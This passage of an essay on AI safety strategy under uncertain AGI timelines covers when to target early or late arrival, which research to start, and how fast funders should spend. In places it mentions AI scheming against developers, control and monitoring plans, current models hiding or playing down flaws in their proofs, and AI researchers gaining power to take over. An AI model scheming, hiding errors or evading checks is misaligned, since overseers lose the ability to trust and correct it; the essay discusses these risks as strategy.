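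The choice of target affects which projects look attractive. The note's examples of work best suited to late arrival include outreach to school and university students, support for politicians at the start of their careers, and building an AI safety community in China. Detailed plans for reducing risk with today's techniques are most useful if AI arrives early.

### Adding the forecast back in

These recommendations compare leverage alone, so a planner has to put the probabilities back in before deciding:

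required ratio of risk reductions = (probability of 2035 ÷ probability of 2027) × (value in 2035 ÷ value in 2027)

Suppose someone gives 15% to the 2027 scenario and 40% to the 2035 one, treating each as a group of similar dates. On Taylor's estimates, they should aim at 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk there by at least (40 ÷ 15) × 1.29, or about 3.4, times as much as in the 2035 scenario. On MacAskill's estimates, the threshold is about 4.1 times. Most of the threshold comes from the forecast. A researcher with special access to a leading AI company might meet it, but someone still learning the field probably wouldn't.

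The probabilities have changed since January. Mother Jones reported in November that Kokotajlo had come to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027 after all. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence naively implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that could kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

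Statements like these show how alarmed some well-informed people are, but they don't include probabilities that a planner could use in the formula. If someone moved to 40% for 2027 and 30% for 2035, the required ratio would fall by nearly three quarters, to about 0.97 on Taylor's estimates and 1.16 on MacAskill's, without any change in either author's view of the future.

The time left to act has also shrunk. When Taylor and MacAskill published the note, almost two years remained until the end of 2027, and just over one remains now. A researcher whose next project takes 18 months can't affect that scenario, however likely it becomes. The higher probability strengthens the case for aiming early only for people who can finish something useful within the year, or who would count a later date, such as 2029, as early.

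### The best reply to broad timelines

In a comment on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with much of the essay but thought that most people should still focus on early arrival. His was the top-voted comment on several forums, and Rob Wiblin asked Ord about it in their interview (transcript in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*).

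Greenblatt argues for aiming effort at early arrival. He thinks early arrival is quite likely, with about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thinks effort has more leverage if AI comes early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the world will have changed less, and the danger will be greater. Working on a near, concrete problem may also help people avoid some of the biases that affect thinking about a distant one. Finally, he expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, generally without doing much harm, while work aimed at late arrival tends to help less if AI comes early.

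Greater danger makes extra effort more valuable only up to a point. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effort increases. A little extra effort then raises p in proportion to p × (1 − p). This product is 0.25 when takeover risk is 50% and 0.09 when it is 10%, so the same effort does nearly three times as much good at the higher risk. But at a risk of 95%, the product falls to about 0.05. This is a reason to aim effort at early arrival if it seems dangerous but manageable, and at later arrival, when success is more likely, if early arrival seems almost hopeless.

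The transfer argument can favor aiming at early arrival even when late arrival is more likely. Suppose a project aimed at early arrival achieves 10 units of good if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late, while a project aimed at late arrival achieves 10 if AI comes late but only 2 if it comes early. The first project is the better choice whenever the chance of early arrival is above one third. If each project were useful only in the case it was aimed at, the threshold would be one half.

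Some work aimed at early arrival would clearly still be useful if AI takes longer. Forethought agrees that such research builds a community that can move on to other problems. But it adds that postponing work aimed at late arrival can make that work less effective. For example, a student movement that starts in 2026 will be much larger in 2040 than one that starts in 2032.

Focusing on early arrival can also do lasting damage. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that a large effort that conveyed confidence in early arrival would look silly if AI came later, making it harder to win attention for the later risk. Ord has a similar worry about people who compromise their principles to please whichever politicians or companies are currently powerful, since others may have replaced them by the time AI arrives. Greenblatt's argument is strongest for technical research that teaches people general skills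 and weaker for political work that depends on today's leaders.

The objection Greenblatt found most sympathetic was that much of the effort should go towards improving the future beyond preventing a takeover, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He accepted neither claim but said he was very uncertain. The objection is close to Taylor and MacAskill's third recommendation. Much of the dispute is about what people are trying to achieve, so a better forecast alone wouldn't settle it.

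### Hedging without everyone making the same bet

In 80,000 Hours' interview, Ord agreed with many of Greenblatt's points. He said he had perhaps focused too much on the chance that AI would arrive before a slow project produced results, and too little on the other advantages of aiming early. But he denied that these advantages applied to everyone. A safety theorist who plans for a distant date may drift into unproductive theory, whereas a person entering government can have a clear plan that takes a decade. Ord thinks the government career is a very reasonable choice if it offers a 50% chance of reaching a senior post in AI policy by 2035. He also thinks it would be a mistake to tell Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, to drop a credible plan for safer AI and look for something quicker.

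Ord supports hedging against early arrival, which means giving it somewhat more of the total effort than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least prepared. This hedge can be large. In the example with 10 units of work, 56% of today's effort went to early arrival, which had a 20% probability, even when each unit of capacity building brought in 5 later units. Ord objects to going further and treating early arrival as if it were certain.

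He suspects that some AI safety specialists already do this. He thinks governments make the opposite and bigger mistake of paying far too little attention to the chance that AI arrives very soon. Wiblin added that even officials who expect early arrival seem to change little about what their governments do. Cotton-Barratt's first model explains why specialists and governments might need opposite advice. Extra work is worth most where little work is being done, so a government with no plan for 2028 could gain a great deal by making one, while the hundredth specialist to join a crowded short-term project may add very little.

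Ord isn't sure how specialists divide their time, because it is hard to see all their work. A reader of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* shared his impression that the community gives too little attention to later dates, perhaps because of social biases. Even so, Greenblatt's advice that most people should aim their work at early arrival could be right if those projects still have room for more good workers. A count of people and money by target date would help settle this, though it would have to deal with the many projects useful at more than one date.

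A community can achieve much more if, as Ord advises, individuals specialise while the community covers every period. For example, an engineer at an AI company might achieve 10 units of good by preparing for early arrival or 4 by preparing for late arrival, while a law student might achieve 1 or 8. If both divide their time equally, together they achieve 5.5 units for early arrival and 6 for late arrival. If the engineer prepares for early arrival and the student for late arrival, they achieve 10 and 8, so they can be right to prepare for different decades even if they share the same forecast.

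This works only if people's choices together cover both early and late arrival. The community will be unprepared for arrival in 2040 if everyone with a flexible career follows the same short-term advice, or in 2028 if everyone waits for a senior position. Individuals can seldom see what others have chosen. Funders and career advisers see many people's plans at once, so they are better placed to notice a period that nobody is preparing for and to offer grants or jobs for that work.

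## Which research is worth starting when the deadline is unknown?

A researcher who has decided which period to prepare for still has to choose a project, and the same hour of work can be worth far more in one year than in another. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, identified five factors that affect when to do different kinds of work. One of them, nearsightedness, favours waiting, and the other four (course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth) favour starting early.

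### Ord's five factors

Nearsightedness means people see distant problems less clearly than near ones. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that some other risk was more serious, that regulation would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway. If she had waited, she would have known better how to use those ten years.

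Course setting is work that changes the direction of a larger effort. It helps most when done early, because a community that trains specialists when it needs generalists loses more the longer it continues. Self-improvement is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end because the graduate has longer to use it. Ord also counts anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse as self-improvement.

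Growth is work that produces more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can do better because recruits bring in others, and Ord thought that one early hour of recruiting could very well produce a hundred later hours of work. He also warned that a movement may lose its values or fall apart if it grows too fast, and that growth slows once the most interested people have joined.

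Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done one after another. However many builders there are, they can't build the tenth floor before the ninth. If a safety problem needs a long chain of discoveries, hiring more researchers in the last year won't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this factor because he didn't know how long such a chain would take. The business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

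He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later. He also thought that an hour spent on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. If both figures use later research as the baseline, an hour of recruitment in 2014 was worth a hundred hours of technical research. These are guesses, but even a ratio of ten would support his conclusion that capacity building should come first and most direct work later.

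The conclusion also depended on the forecasts of the time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers. Ord therefore expected 25 to 35 years to pass before most of the risk arrived. He thought the best career advice might change over that time from movement building to gathering flexible resources, such as money and influence, and then to specialist technical work. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect or help with fundraising.

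### Was the following decade well spent?

Readers of the essay objected within days. One argued that doing interesting research is a better way to attract researchers than talking about research, which attracts people who like to talk. The same reader also thought that hands-on work teaches things planning can't, that a movement might disband before its members started the real work, and that an excellent AI researcher should do AI research instead of recruiting. Another reader anticipated Cotton-Barratt's neglectedness argument, reasoning that early work would count for more if AI might arrive in 10 years but most safety research would happen after 20.

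Later forecasts strengthened the case for having started direct work sooner. Someone who planned in 2014 to switch to direct work halfway to 2040 would switch in 2027. If AI arrives in December 2030, which was Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast in early 2026, the halfway point was in 2022.

Nearsightedness may also have been less of a problem than Ord feared, at least for some theoretical work. In a 2016 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that human-level AI might come from large neural networks coupled to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and trained by reinforcement learning. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) judged the essay a good description of current AI, though he thought it had undervalued the scientific study of existing systems. He was assessing his own work, and one good guess is weak evidence of how accurate such guesses are on average.

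In January 2026 Toby Tremlett brought the essay back to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and asked whether the community should have invested more in its own growth over the last decade, at the expense of research. One commenter, Mjreard, leaned towards yes, because the community still had too few talented and powerful people for the biggest problems and had several times drained staff and money from growth programmes that worked. But Mjreard called the decade a marked success and was reluctant to second-guess it. Ulf Graf suggested learning from the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre answered largely from her belief that people worried about early arrival dominate the discussion too much.

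Three comments can't settle the question, which assumes that people must choose between doing research and growing the field. They don't always have to, and Allan Dafoe's early work did both. Writing for Forethought in 2026, Ord recalled meeting Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

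### From safeguards to new fields

Ord's factors still apply, but planners now have much less time than he assumed. The table gives the chance that a project starting in January 2027 will take effect before arrival. The payoff delays are round numbers, the two forecasts are for slightly different events, and both predate the evidence that shortened many forecasts in November.

| Example | Takes effect | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Ord, March 2026 |
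|---|---|---|---|
| A new method for understanding neural networks | January 2029 | 72% | About 90% |
| A doctorate | January 2031 | About 50% | About 80% |
| A new research field | January 2037 | 24% | A little over 50% |

According to the November figures from Lifland and colleagues, even a project that takes all of 2027 has only a 35–65% chance of finishing in time, unless someone deliberately slows AI development.

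**Testing and safeguards.** The case for immediately usable work predates those figures. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025), who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, imagined an AI company that firmly expects to build AGI by 2027. The company will follow any safety plan he gives it but won't accept a delay of more than three months. He assumed no scientific breakthroughs, so his plan relies on better versions of existing tools. At a minimum, it aims to prevent anyone from stealing the most capable models and to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research is not successfully scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers.

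His first layer contains what he thinks any plan must include. Companies should keep their models reasoning in words that people can read, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and makes high-stakes uses five times as expensive. They should monitor that reasoning and the models' actions, partly with detectors so simple that a company could run thousands of them at almost no extra cost. They should also develop control, a set of procedures meant to keep a model's work safe even if the model is scheming. The rest of the layer is better tests, stronger security and research on why models scheme.

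The first commenter noted that the plan leaves nearly everything to the companies because it assumes governments won't react in time. A plan built around governments might instead include showing officials what dangerous models can do and preparing emergency measures before anyone asks for them.

Safeguards are more valuable if advanced AI arrives early, since little else will be ready. If it arrives late, much of the work on them will be out of date. Test results for a model released in 2026 will mean little in 2035, and engineers will have to rebuild any detector that depends on how one model behaves. The test methods and the people who know how to use them will stay useful for longer. So will a company's practice of testing models before relying on them, if new managers keep it.

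Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. Hobbhahn puts fundamental work of this kind in his second layer. He wants it to continue but considers it too risky to rely on if only two or three years remain. He prefers applying the best existing tools to a company's newest model, for example to build a detector of bad behaviour, which could take months instead of years.

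The value of each kind of interpretability research therefore depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives early, a full account of how networks work would be unfinished, but a rough detector might already be in use. With ten more years, the full account could be worth far more, because people could apply it to models that don't exist yet. It would lose much of that value if developers moved to a very different kind of AI, and Ord notes that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote.

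**Theoretical alignment research.** Theorists try to work out how people could know that a very capable AI will do what they intend. Their work may produce nothing usable for years, so it is an obvious candidate for cutting. Christiano disagreed so strongly that he returned in 2026 to head the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does such work.

He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman. People might then slow AI development, but he expects this to gain them months or years, and he thinks even a four-year delay is less likely than not. He also expects emergencies to take up most of people's attention during that time, so researchers should do as much of the thinking as they can beforehand.

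ARC wants to explain how a network produces its behaviour, precisely enough to predict what the network will do in new situations. Researchers would then use those predictions to train it better. For this to work, every behaviour must have such an explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. Finding the explanation must also be not much harder than training the network to behave that way, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

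Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce a 20% risk of AI takeover to 19.6%, and thinks very few other projects offer as much. He was recruiting for ARC when he published these numbers, so they may be biased in its favor. He also acknowledged a good argument against joining, which is that existing methods may work in principle. In that case, the main danger is that companies apply them badly, and more people should work on applying them well.

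ARC's research looks like a better bet because it could fail quickly. If the approach is wrong, Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that ARC's researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months. Suppose a five-year project has a 10% chance of success, and a test after one year would expose half of the failures. The test cuts the project's expected length from 5 years to 3.2, so the same budget pays for over 50% more attempts. When the deadline is unknown, a slow project with an early test is much easier to justify than one that produces no evidence until the end.

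Funders can also back several theories at once. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the theory group Timaeus had founded a nonprofit, Sequent (since renamed Resolution), to pursue a range of neglected approaches. In an interview with Tom Reed that month, its cofounder Geoffrey Irving warned that nobody has a strong argument that the AI companies' own safety plans will work. If five independent projects each had a 10% chance of success, there would be a 41% chance that at least one succeeded. The real figure would be lower, because theories about the same problem often share assumptions and fail together.

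If advanced AI arrives late, theorists will have time to finish their work, and general results about neural networks will still apply when current models are replaced. If it arrives early, they will probably have only partial results, whose value will depend on whether AI systems can complete them.

**Doctoral training.** How much a doctoral student loses if AI arrives early depends on what they do before finishing. A student who tests current models from the first year may lose little if AI arrives in 2029, but one who spends three years preparing to attack a single theorem could lose nearly everything. If AI arrives late, the training makes every later working year more valuable. General skills such as statistics and experimental design are the safest to acquire, because the student can apply them to problems that nobody has noticed yet.

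**Founding a field** takes the longest, but its effects can grow the most. If the deadline comes early, the founders will have only a few papers and a small group of colleagues, but if they get a decade or more, those colleagues can train others. Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, a community of donors that he and William MacAskill launched in 2009. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates their combined impact at thousands of times what he could have achieved alone. But he chose this example and AI governance because they succeeded, and nobody has a comparable list of failed fields and movements. Founders can protect themselves by starting with research that would be useful even if nobody joined them, much as Ord's critic advised in 2014.

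### When AI does much of the research

These estimates assume that people do the work, but AI systems may soon do much of it. Safety groups are already preparing for this. ARC is hiring someone to automate its research as quickly as possible, and David Demitri Africa describes early plans at LASR and FAR, two other research organisations, to automate their projects.

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that a theoretical agenda that would take people decades could be worth advancing even if AI arrived in two years. AI systems doing research could take up the unfinished theory, and people who had made some progress on it could direct them better. Without that progress, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study.

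Charbel-Raphaël, one of the commenters, accepted that giving a future AI a half-finished paper is probably better than giving it nothing. But he guessed that early arrival still reduces the value of such research by a factor of about ten. Theory takes time away from work on current models or on policy, and a mistaken theory could mislead the AI researchers. He also suspected that theorists might like Nesov's argument because it gives them a reason to carry on.

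Other commenters discussed whether anyone would ask an AI to finish the work. Nikola Jurkovic expected AI companies to ignore a research agenda that their leaders didn't respect, so he wanted theorists to focus on building credibility and a widely accepted explanation of how their work would help. John Wentworth replied that outsiders could use publicly available models instead. Lucas Teixeira doubted this, because companies whose AI could automate research would probably keep most of their computing power for themselves. Theorists can't know who is right, but an agenda that others can understand and respect is useful either way.

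Some strategy researchers would postpone most questions that AI will soon be able to study far more thoroughly than people can. Ord calculated that if there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than a hundred times as much work on a topic before anyone needs the answer, work done on it today loses about half its expected value. At 90%, it loses about nine tenths. With logarithmic returns, the community should put half as much total work into a topic with a 50% chance as into an equally important topic that AI won't cover in time, and a tenth as much into one with a 90% chance.

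A factor of two often won't change what a particular person should do, given how much their options differ, but a factor of ten usually will. Ord thinks people can seldom be more than 90% sure that AI will do the work in time. Outsiders may not have access to the best models, people may need the answer early enough to persuade others, and AI may become good at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. Supporters of postponement think 90% confidence is easier to reach for problems that will arise only after AI has transformed research. This seems right for questions like how to divide up distant galaxies, but much less so for how to make the first automated researchers safe.

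AI also does better on tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is far lower, though it comes from a different set of tasks. Human projects that mainly involve writing such software are now among the easiest for AI to overtake. A project that makes answers to a safety question easier to check could let AI do much more useful work.

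Mathematics could benefit early from advances in AI. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* predicts that solving problems may stop being the bottleneck in theoretical alignment, and that skill at posing them will matter more. Its author finds that most current models hide or play down flaws in their proofs when they can't fully solve a problem, and therefore wants a computer to check every step, which is called formal verification. Such a check can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether the assumptions describe a real AI system. Theorists who can turn a vague worry about AI into a precise statement may therefore become more valuable as AI gets better at proofs.

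Most safety research is harder to check than a proof, which creates a dilemma that Ajeya Cotra described to 80,000 Hours. If people check all the research AIs produce, they slow the work down, but if they stop checking before they have good reason to trust the AIs, they give them the power to take over. Christiano also has doubts about relying on AI help that comes late, because AI may produce strategic and conceptual work that only looks good, and people may not understand its solutions quickly enough to trust them. Even very capable AI will have trouble dividing some problems among many copies over a short period, a limit Ord describes as serial depth.

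Jurkovic advises delaying projects that need a lot of engineering, but how well this works depends on when AI help arrives. Suppose a project would take a researcher 24 months, and AI help that makes the work eight times faster arrives after 12. A researcher who starts now finishes after 13.5 months, and one who waits for the help finishes after 15. Waiting delays the result by six weeks but frees a year for other work. If the help takes three years to arrive, however, the researcher who waits finishes after 39 months instead of 24.

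Waiting is reasonable for a large programming project that nobody needs soon, but it makes little sense for the tests, monitoring methods and theory that people need before they can safely use AI researchers.

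## How fast should a funder spend?

A funder who has found good projects still has to decide how much of their capital to spend this year. Saved money earns returns, and the funder can spend it later with better knowledge of what works. But saved money is worth little if AI arrives before the funder spends it.

If capital grows by 8.5% a year, roughly the historical return on large American companies' shares, a dollar becomes about $1.50 after five years. Toby Ord's forecast gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then, so the expected amount available before it arrives is $1.20. On Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, the chance is about 50% and the expected amount is 75 cents. A funder who accepts Kokotajlo's forecast should save the dollar only if they expect to learn enough in five years to make it a third more effective.

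The choice is more complicated for a funder with billions, because spending a lot in one year has diminishing returns. Such a funder needs a spending rate, the share of its capital to spend each year.

### Earlier models

The economist Philip Trammell argues for patient philanthropy, in which donors invest their money so that later generations can give away more and choose better (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*). At 5% a year above inflation, a fund grows about 130-fold in a century. How much to spend in the meantime depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a donor gives less weight to later benefits. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) restates a standard result that if every doubling of annual spending adds the same benefit, a donor spending alone should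 spend a constant share of capital equal to the discount rate. A donor with a 1% discount rate should therefore spend 1% a year. A yearly chance that AI makes the money useless has the same effect as a discount, so a 10% chance would raise that donor's best spending rate to about 11%. This makes patience much easier to justify if AI arrives late.

Michael Dickens built a model in which a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on AI safety research, without knowing how much research is needed. If the funder has paid for too little when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder benefits from whatever money is left. With a 50% chance of AGI by about 2050, the best spending rate peaked at 3% a year. If the median forecast for AGI was a century away, the best rate was zero for 50 years and then about 1%. Even with a median ten years away, it was 5% a year for the first decade and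 1–2% afterwards. These rates are low partly because the funder wants to have money left after AGI. In an earlier draft that gave leftover money no value, the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it.

### A model of research and influence

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) also gave no value to money left unspent when AGI arrives. Cook has since defended this assumption, guessing that capital probably won't be useful after AGI. The model has a single funder who controls all AI safety money and wants only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Users can define "well" themselves, for example as avoiding an existential catastrophe.

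Each year the funder divides the money between research, influence and savings. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and AI models that are safe to use. Influence is control over how others develop AI, whether through personal connections or through laws. Three equations describe how the amounts change:

money: M′ = rM − x − y

research: R′ = x^η · R^α + λR

influence: I′ = c · y^η · I^α + λI

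M is the funder's money, R is the research built up so far, and I is the influence built up so far. A prime (′) marks the yearly rate of change. The funder spends x a year on research and y on influence, and the remaining money grows at rate r. The exponent η sets how quickly returns diminish within a year. If α is positive, research or influence gets cheaper as more of it accumulates, and if α is negative, it gets more expensive. If λ is negative, existing research or influence decays. The variable c is the amount of influence a dollar buys, which falls as more people compete for influence.

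The values of η, α and λ differ between research and influence. Cook guessed all of them and gave 90% confidence intervals, shown here in brackets.

| Input | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to spending, η | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.6) | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| Effect of the existing amount, α | 0 (−1.5 to 1) | 0.3 (−0.75 to 1) |
| Yearly growth or decay, λ | −0.03 (−0.2 to −0.01) | −0.25 (−3 to −0.15) |

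(The published influence equation subtracts its last term, but because λ is negative, influence decays only if the term is added.)

With these values, doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research that year. Spending $100 million in each of ten years therefore buys about five times as much research as spending $1 billion in a single year, ignoring decay. This is the main reason the funder should not save everything until AI is close. Influence loses half its value in under three years, much faster than research, because the companies that safety advocates know well may fall behind their competitors.

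Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ is the relative importance of research, which Cook set at 0.6. The exponent ρ sets how well research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, so a funder could succeed with research alone. At very negative values, preparedness depends almost entirely on whichever is scarcer. Cook chose 0.3, reasoning that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

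The chance of success if AGI arrives at a particular time, Q, is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that time:

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and k sets how steep the curve is. Like the logistic curve for takeover risk, this one is steepest at 50% and nearly flat at either end.

The funder then chooses the spending plan that makes U as large as possible:

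U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

The integral multiplies the chance of success at each time t by p(t), the probability density of arrival at that time, and adds up the results from the present into the indefinite future, much as the expected-value sum does for separate periods. The factor e^(−dt) gives less weight to later dates because some other catastrophe might make the work irrelevant first. With Cook's discount rate d of 2% a year, success in 2100 counts about a fifth as much as success in 2022.

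A computer searches for the best plan using optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing a whole course of action over time. Under the best plan, an extra dollar is equally valuable, counting all its later effects, whether the funder spends it on research or influence or saves it. The search can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

### From 5% to 35% a year

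Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three forecasts and three levels of difficulty. The chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 was 4% at the hardest level, 10% at the medium level and 25% at the easiest. The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022–2030. The figures in brackets show how much higher U is under the best plan than under a constant spending rate of 4% a year.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
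|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 6–8% (6%) | 5–9% (2%) |

The bottom row gives ranges because the paper's figures vary slightly from one part to another. Every rate in the table is higher than what funders were spending, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3% of capital a year. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. If it had set aside at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion for AI risk, its rate was below 3%.

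The gains from better timing are moderate. With the standard inputs, U is 0.32 under the best plan, or roughly a 32% chance of success after discounting. If that is 15% better than another plan, the other plan's U is about 0.28. To get a similar improvement from money alone, the funder would need about a third more capital.

A funder should spend fastest on a hard problem if the median arrival date is 2030, but on an easy one if it is 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped curve relating preparedness to the chance of success probably explains this. The funder needs only about 5.5 more units of preparedness to reach a 50% chance on an easy problem, compared with 64 on a hard one. The first extra unit adds nearly 4 percentage points to the chance of success on the easy problem and only 0.2 on the hard one.

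A funder working on a hard problem can wait if AI will probably arrive late. Small amounts spent now achieve little, and some of that progress is lost over time, while savings can grow enough to fund an effort so large that each extra dollar achieves much more. If AI is likely to arrive by 2030, savings have no time to grow, and the funder's best chance is to spend heavily at once. Easy problems give good returns immediately, so they are worth funding early even if AI will probably arrive late.

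Cook and Corlouer found that saving for the case where AI comes late is only occasionally the best plan for a funder who expects it early. In their example where saving was best, the chance of success in 2022 was just 0.1%, but the funder could reach the steep part of the curve within a few decades. The discount rate was also low, and research could largely replace influence. But a funder whose median arrival date is 2050 should sometimes spend quickly, when influence is essential and will soon cost much more.

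### How much the results depend on guesses

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook had thought about each for at least five minutes, but about some for no longer than that. As expected, the best spending rate rises if the discount rate is higher or if returns diminish more slowly, and falls if the community's money grows more slowly. Other effects are less intuitive. For example, the funder should spend faster if research gets cheaper as it accumulates, but also if it gets more expensive. Cook and Corlouer left explaining this result to later work.

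In November 2022 Cook ran a more cautious version that used distributions instead of single guesses for nearly all the inputs. Among plans that spend a fixed share of capital every year, the best spent 4–6%. Among plans that could change rate once, in 2030, the best spent about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. Cook tried only a small number of random combinations, so these figures are rough. They still support spending more than 3%, but are far below most of the rates in the table. A funder who is unsure about the inputs should give these results more weight than the 35%.

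Cook and Corlouer also tried a different model, in which the funder's capacity includes people, skills and trust as well as money. The funder can let this capacity grow or use it up on direct work, whose value fades within a few years. The best plan used no more than about 3% of capacity a year at first if the median arrival date was 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it was 2030. This resembles Ord's advice to build capacity first and do most direct work later.

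They thought the model's biggest weakness was how it treats research the funder does not pay for. Academics and AI companies also work on safety, and if they do enough of it, the funder's timing hardly matters. The model also assumes that money cannot delay AGI. A campaign that delayed it by two years could be worth far more than the model implies, which would favour earlier spending on influence.

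### A warning shortly before arrival

Saved money would be more useful if funders knew when to spend it. Cook and Corlouer use the term "fire alarm" for a recognised warning that AGI is close. In their model, the funder then knows exactly how long remains and spends part of the remaining capital at a steady rate until AGI arrives. Their main results do not include a fire alarm.

If the funder can spend 10% of the money during a six-month warning, U is 36% higher than with no warning. If the funder can spend 20% during a one-year warning, U is 56% higher. The possibility of a warning also raises the best spending rate beforehand, which is surprising because it gives the funder a new reason to save. This may be because last-minute spending works like extra starting capital, helping the funder reach the steep part of the success curve.

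Trammell found an error that makes these figures unreliable. Cook assumed that returns diminish faster during an alarm and lowered the research exponent η from 0.3 to 0.05. But the effect of changing an exponent depends on the unit of money, so the choice of unit determines which kind of spending looks better. If $100 million a year is measured in millions, it produces 100^0.3, or about 4 units of research, in ordinary times and 100^0.05, or about 1.3, during an alarm. If it is measured in billions, it produces about 0.5 units in ordinary times and 0.9 during an alarm.

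Cook called this part of the model "subtly problematic" and had not recalculated the results. The error does not affect the spending rates in the table, because they assume no alarm. The November version also avoids it, since its returns to spending are the same before and after an alarm. But Trammell thought the model contained other mistakes large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable, and advised anyone building on it to check the details very carefully.

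The alarm is also unrealistically clear. In practice, people would argue about whether a warning was genuine, and some of the funder's money would be in shares it could not sell quickly. The safest lesson is that funders should plan in advance how they would spend money quickly.

### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022, and some of their inputs were out of date within weeks. They estimated that donors connected to effective altruism had $32.3 billion, including $17 billion held by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November. They had based their starting budget of $4 billion for AI safety partly on the $32.3 billion estimate, so it was probably too high at the time.

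Funding has since grown a great deal. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. Cook hoped to update the model with new figures for funding and timelines, and later used it to estimate the value of better forecasts.

Forecasts of arrival dates have moved even more. In October 2022 the Metaculus median for AGI was 2040, and in March 2026 Forethought reported an average of about five years away. The dates in the table's columns also need adjusting, because a median of 2030 was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote. The equivalent today is late 2034. Ord's median of 2038 falls between the first two columns, and the median Kokotajlo gave in early 2026 is sooner than any column's.

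On this reading of the table, a funder would spend between 12% and 30% a year at medium difficulty under Ord's forecast, and perhaps more under Kokotajlo's. But a funder should not adopt those figures directly, because two changes would alter the best rate, possibly by a lot. People have built up four more years of research and influence, and competition for influence over AI companies has changed. Anyone using the model today needs to re-estimate all the main inputs, not just the arrival date.

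### More than one funder

Trammell also objected to the assumption that one funder controls the whole AI safety budget. He thought the general approach was sound for such a funder, provided that other groups, such as AI developers, would not react. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how other donors will respond. That makes the problem a game, which quickly becomes too complicated to solve as one adds realistic details.

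Trammell studied a simple game in which two funders pay for the same public good but one is more patient. In the simplest equilibria, the impatient funder pays for everything at first, while the patient one saves everything and pays later. The impatient funder has an advantage because they can spend early, knowing the other will have to cover later needs.

For example, suppose one funder has 16 units of money and another has 4, to spend over two years without interest. Returns are logarithmic in the total spent each year. The larger funder cares twice as much about the first year as the second, while the smaller one cares equally about both. Alone, the larger funder would spend 10.7 units in the first year and 5.3 in the second. If the larger funder expects the smaller one to save all 4 units for the second year, it spends 13.3 in the first year and 2.7 in the second. Total spending in the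 second year rises from 5.3 to 6.7, so in effect two thirds of the smaller funder's savings pays for more spending in the first year.

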